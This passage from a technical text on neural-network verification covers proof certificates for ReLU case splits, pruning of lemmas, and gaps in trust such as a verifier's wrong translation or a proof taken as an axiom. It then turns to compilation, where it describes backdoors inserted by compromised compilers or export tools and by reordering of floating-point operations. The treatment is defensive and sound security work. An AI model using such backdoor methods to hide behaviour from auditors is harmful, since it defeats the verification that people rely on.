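where a and b are the values before the two ReLUs, and p and q the values after them. The certificate first needs a lemma. Adding the first two equations gives a + b = 0. Since a is at least 0 in this case, b is at most 0, so the right neuron is off and q = 0. The leaf then lists the coefficients 1, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each equation by its coefficient and adding the results gives

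> y − q − x = 0

But y is above 1.2, q is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is above 0.2 and can't be zero. The other case is symmetric.

The checker doesn't need to search. It confirms that the forks cover every case, does the multiplications and additions at each leaf, and compares the result with the limits on the variables. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof.

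The certificates can be very large. For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network on average. In this encoding, such a network has about 600 equations, so a certificate that stored every coefficient in eight bytes would take about 180 MB, not counting the lemmas. Checking the leaves would take roughly half a billion multiplications, which is manageable, though using exact fractions would slow the checking.

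Verifiers also record many useless lemmas. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas its contradiction uses, then the lemmas those depend on, and delete the rest. They then look for unnecessary dependencies. In the example, if the solver already had an upper bound of 0.1 on q, the left side would still be above 0.1 and the leaf would not need the lemma.

On average, depending on the benchmark, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. However, the method removes only lemmas. A valid proof must still include every leaf, so doubling the size of the search still doubles the number of leaves to check.

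A valid certificate can prove a property of the wrong network. If a verifier translates an average-pooling layer into the wrong equations, it can still produce a valid proof about those equations. The checker must therefore build the equations from the network and property files itself, or someone must verify the translation separately.

Larger proofs can depend on a verifier's answer in the same way. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network which chooses antibiotic doses never lets the modelled drug concentration exceed a safe limit. Marabou checks that a single dose is safe, and a proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, extends this to any number of doses. But the Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so Rocq would accept that result even if Marabou were wrong.

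The proof also relies on approximations of two exponentials, which another program calculates. The paper swaps the two when it explains which to round up and which to round down. This may be only a mistake in the text, but if the specification contained the same error, the approximations would be rounded in the unsafe direction.

### Why the fastest verifiers seldom write certificates

In principle, a bound-propagation verifier already has the numbers it needs for a certificate. A checker could take the α and β values recorded for each case and recompute the bound exactly. The main difficulty is probably the amount of data, because the α slopes for one batch of cases can exceed a gigabyte and a single question can need many batches. Saving all those values would slow the search, and recomputing the bounds in exact arithmetic would lose most of the GPU's speed.

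The checker would also need a proved rule for every relaxation and cutting plane that the verifier uses. Isac and colleagues' proof format covers piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU, but not softmax or sigmoid gates. Zhou and colleagues say that each existing method for producing proofs works only with a specific verifier. The contest's organisers say that requiring certificates for UNSAT answers is a longer-term goal.

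### From the verified graph to the chip

Even a checked proof about an ONNX file doesn't apply to a program that computes something else. A compiler merges operations, reorders them, chooses a GPU routine for each and sometimes switches to a shorter number format. An attacker can also exploit compilation, as in ImpNet, a backdoor described by Childress and colleagues that a compromised compiler inserts into its internal version of the graph. The original model doesn't contain the backdoor, so inspecting or verifying that model can't reveal it. The researchers also report tampered export tools that added hidden branches while saving a model, so an auditor should verify the exported file rather than the source code.

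A reproducible build lets an auditor check where a compiled file came from. The supplier publishes the source model, the exact compiler version and all its settings, and anyone can repeat the compilation and compare the result bit by bit. A match rules out later tampering with the file. Compilers for neural networks often time several routines on the machine and keep the fastest, so the supplier must record those choices too. A reproducible build can't expose a compromised compiler, which inserts the same backdoor every time. A second, independent compiler could help, but its output would normally differ even without a backdoor.

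A compiler works in passes, each of which makes one kind of change to the graph. After each pass, an equivalence tool like those in the previous section can try to prove that the new graph computes the same function as the old one. If all these per-pass proofs succeed, a property proved for the first graph also holds for the last. The compiler itself doesn't have to be simple or trustworthy, because a change that altered the function would fail the check.

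These proofs still rely on the equivalence tool and its description of each operation being correct. Most also assume that the order of addition in a + b + c doesn't matter, so they allow the kind of change that opens the backdoors of Szász and colleagues. Requiring identical rounding would prevent this but rule out many useful optimisations. A pass that converts 32-bit numbers to 8-bit changes the function itself, so it needs a proved limit on the difference instead of a proof of equality.

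The last graph still has to be compiled into machine code. Chip makers supply many of the GPU routines, often without source code, and current software verifiers can't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The auditor also has to trust the driver and the chip, which an attacker could have altered too.

The verifier's results can help an auditor choose what to test, though testing can't replace the missing proofs. The auditor can take the inputs for which the property holds by the smallest margin and run them on the actual chip, with the batch sizes and number formats that will be used in deployment. Jia and Rinard found their counterexamples close to such inputs.
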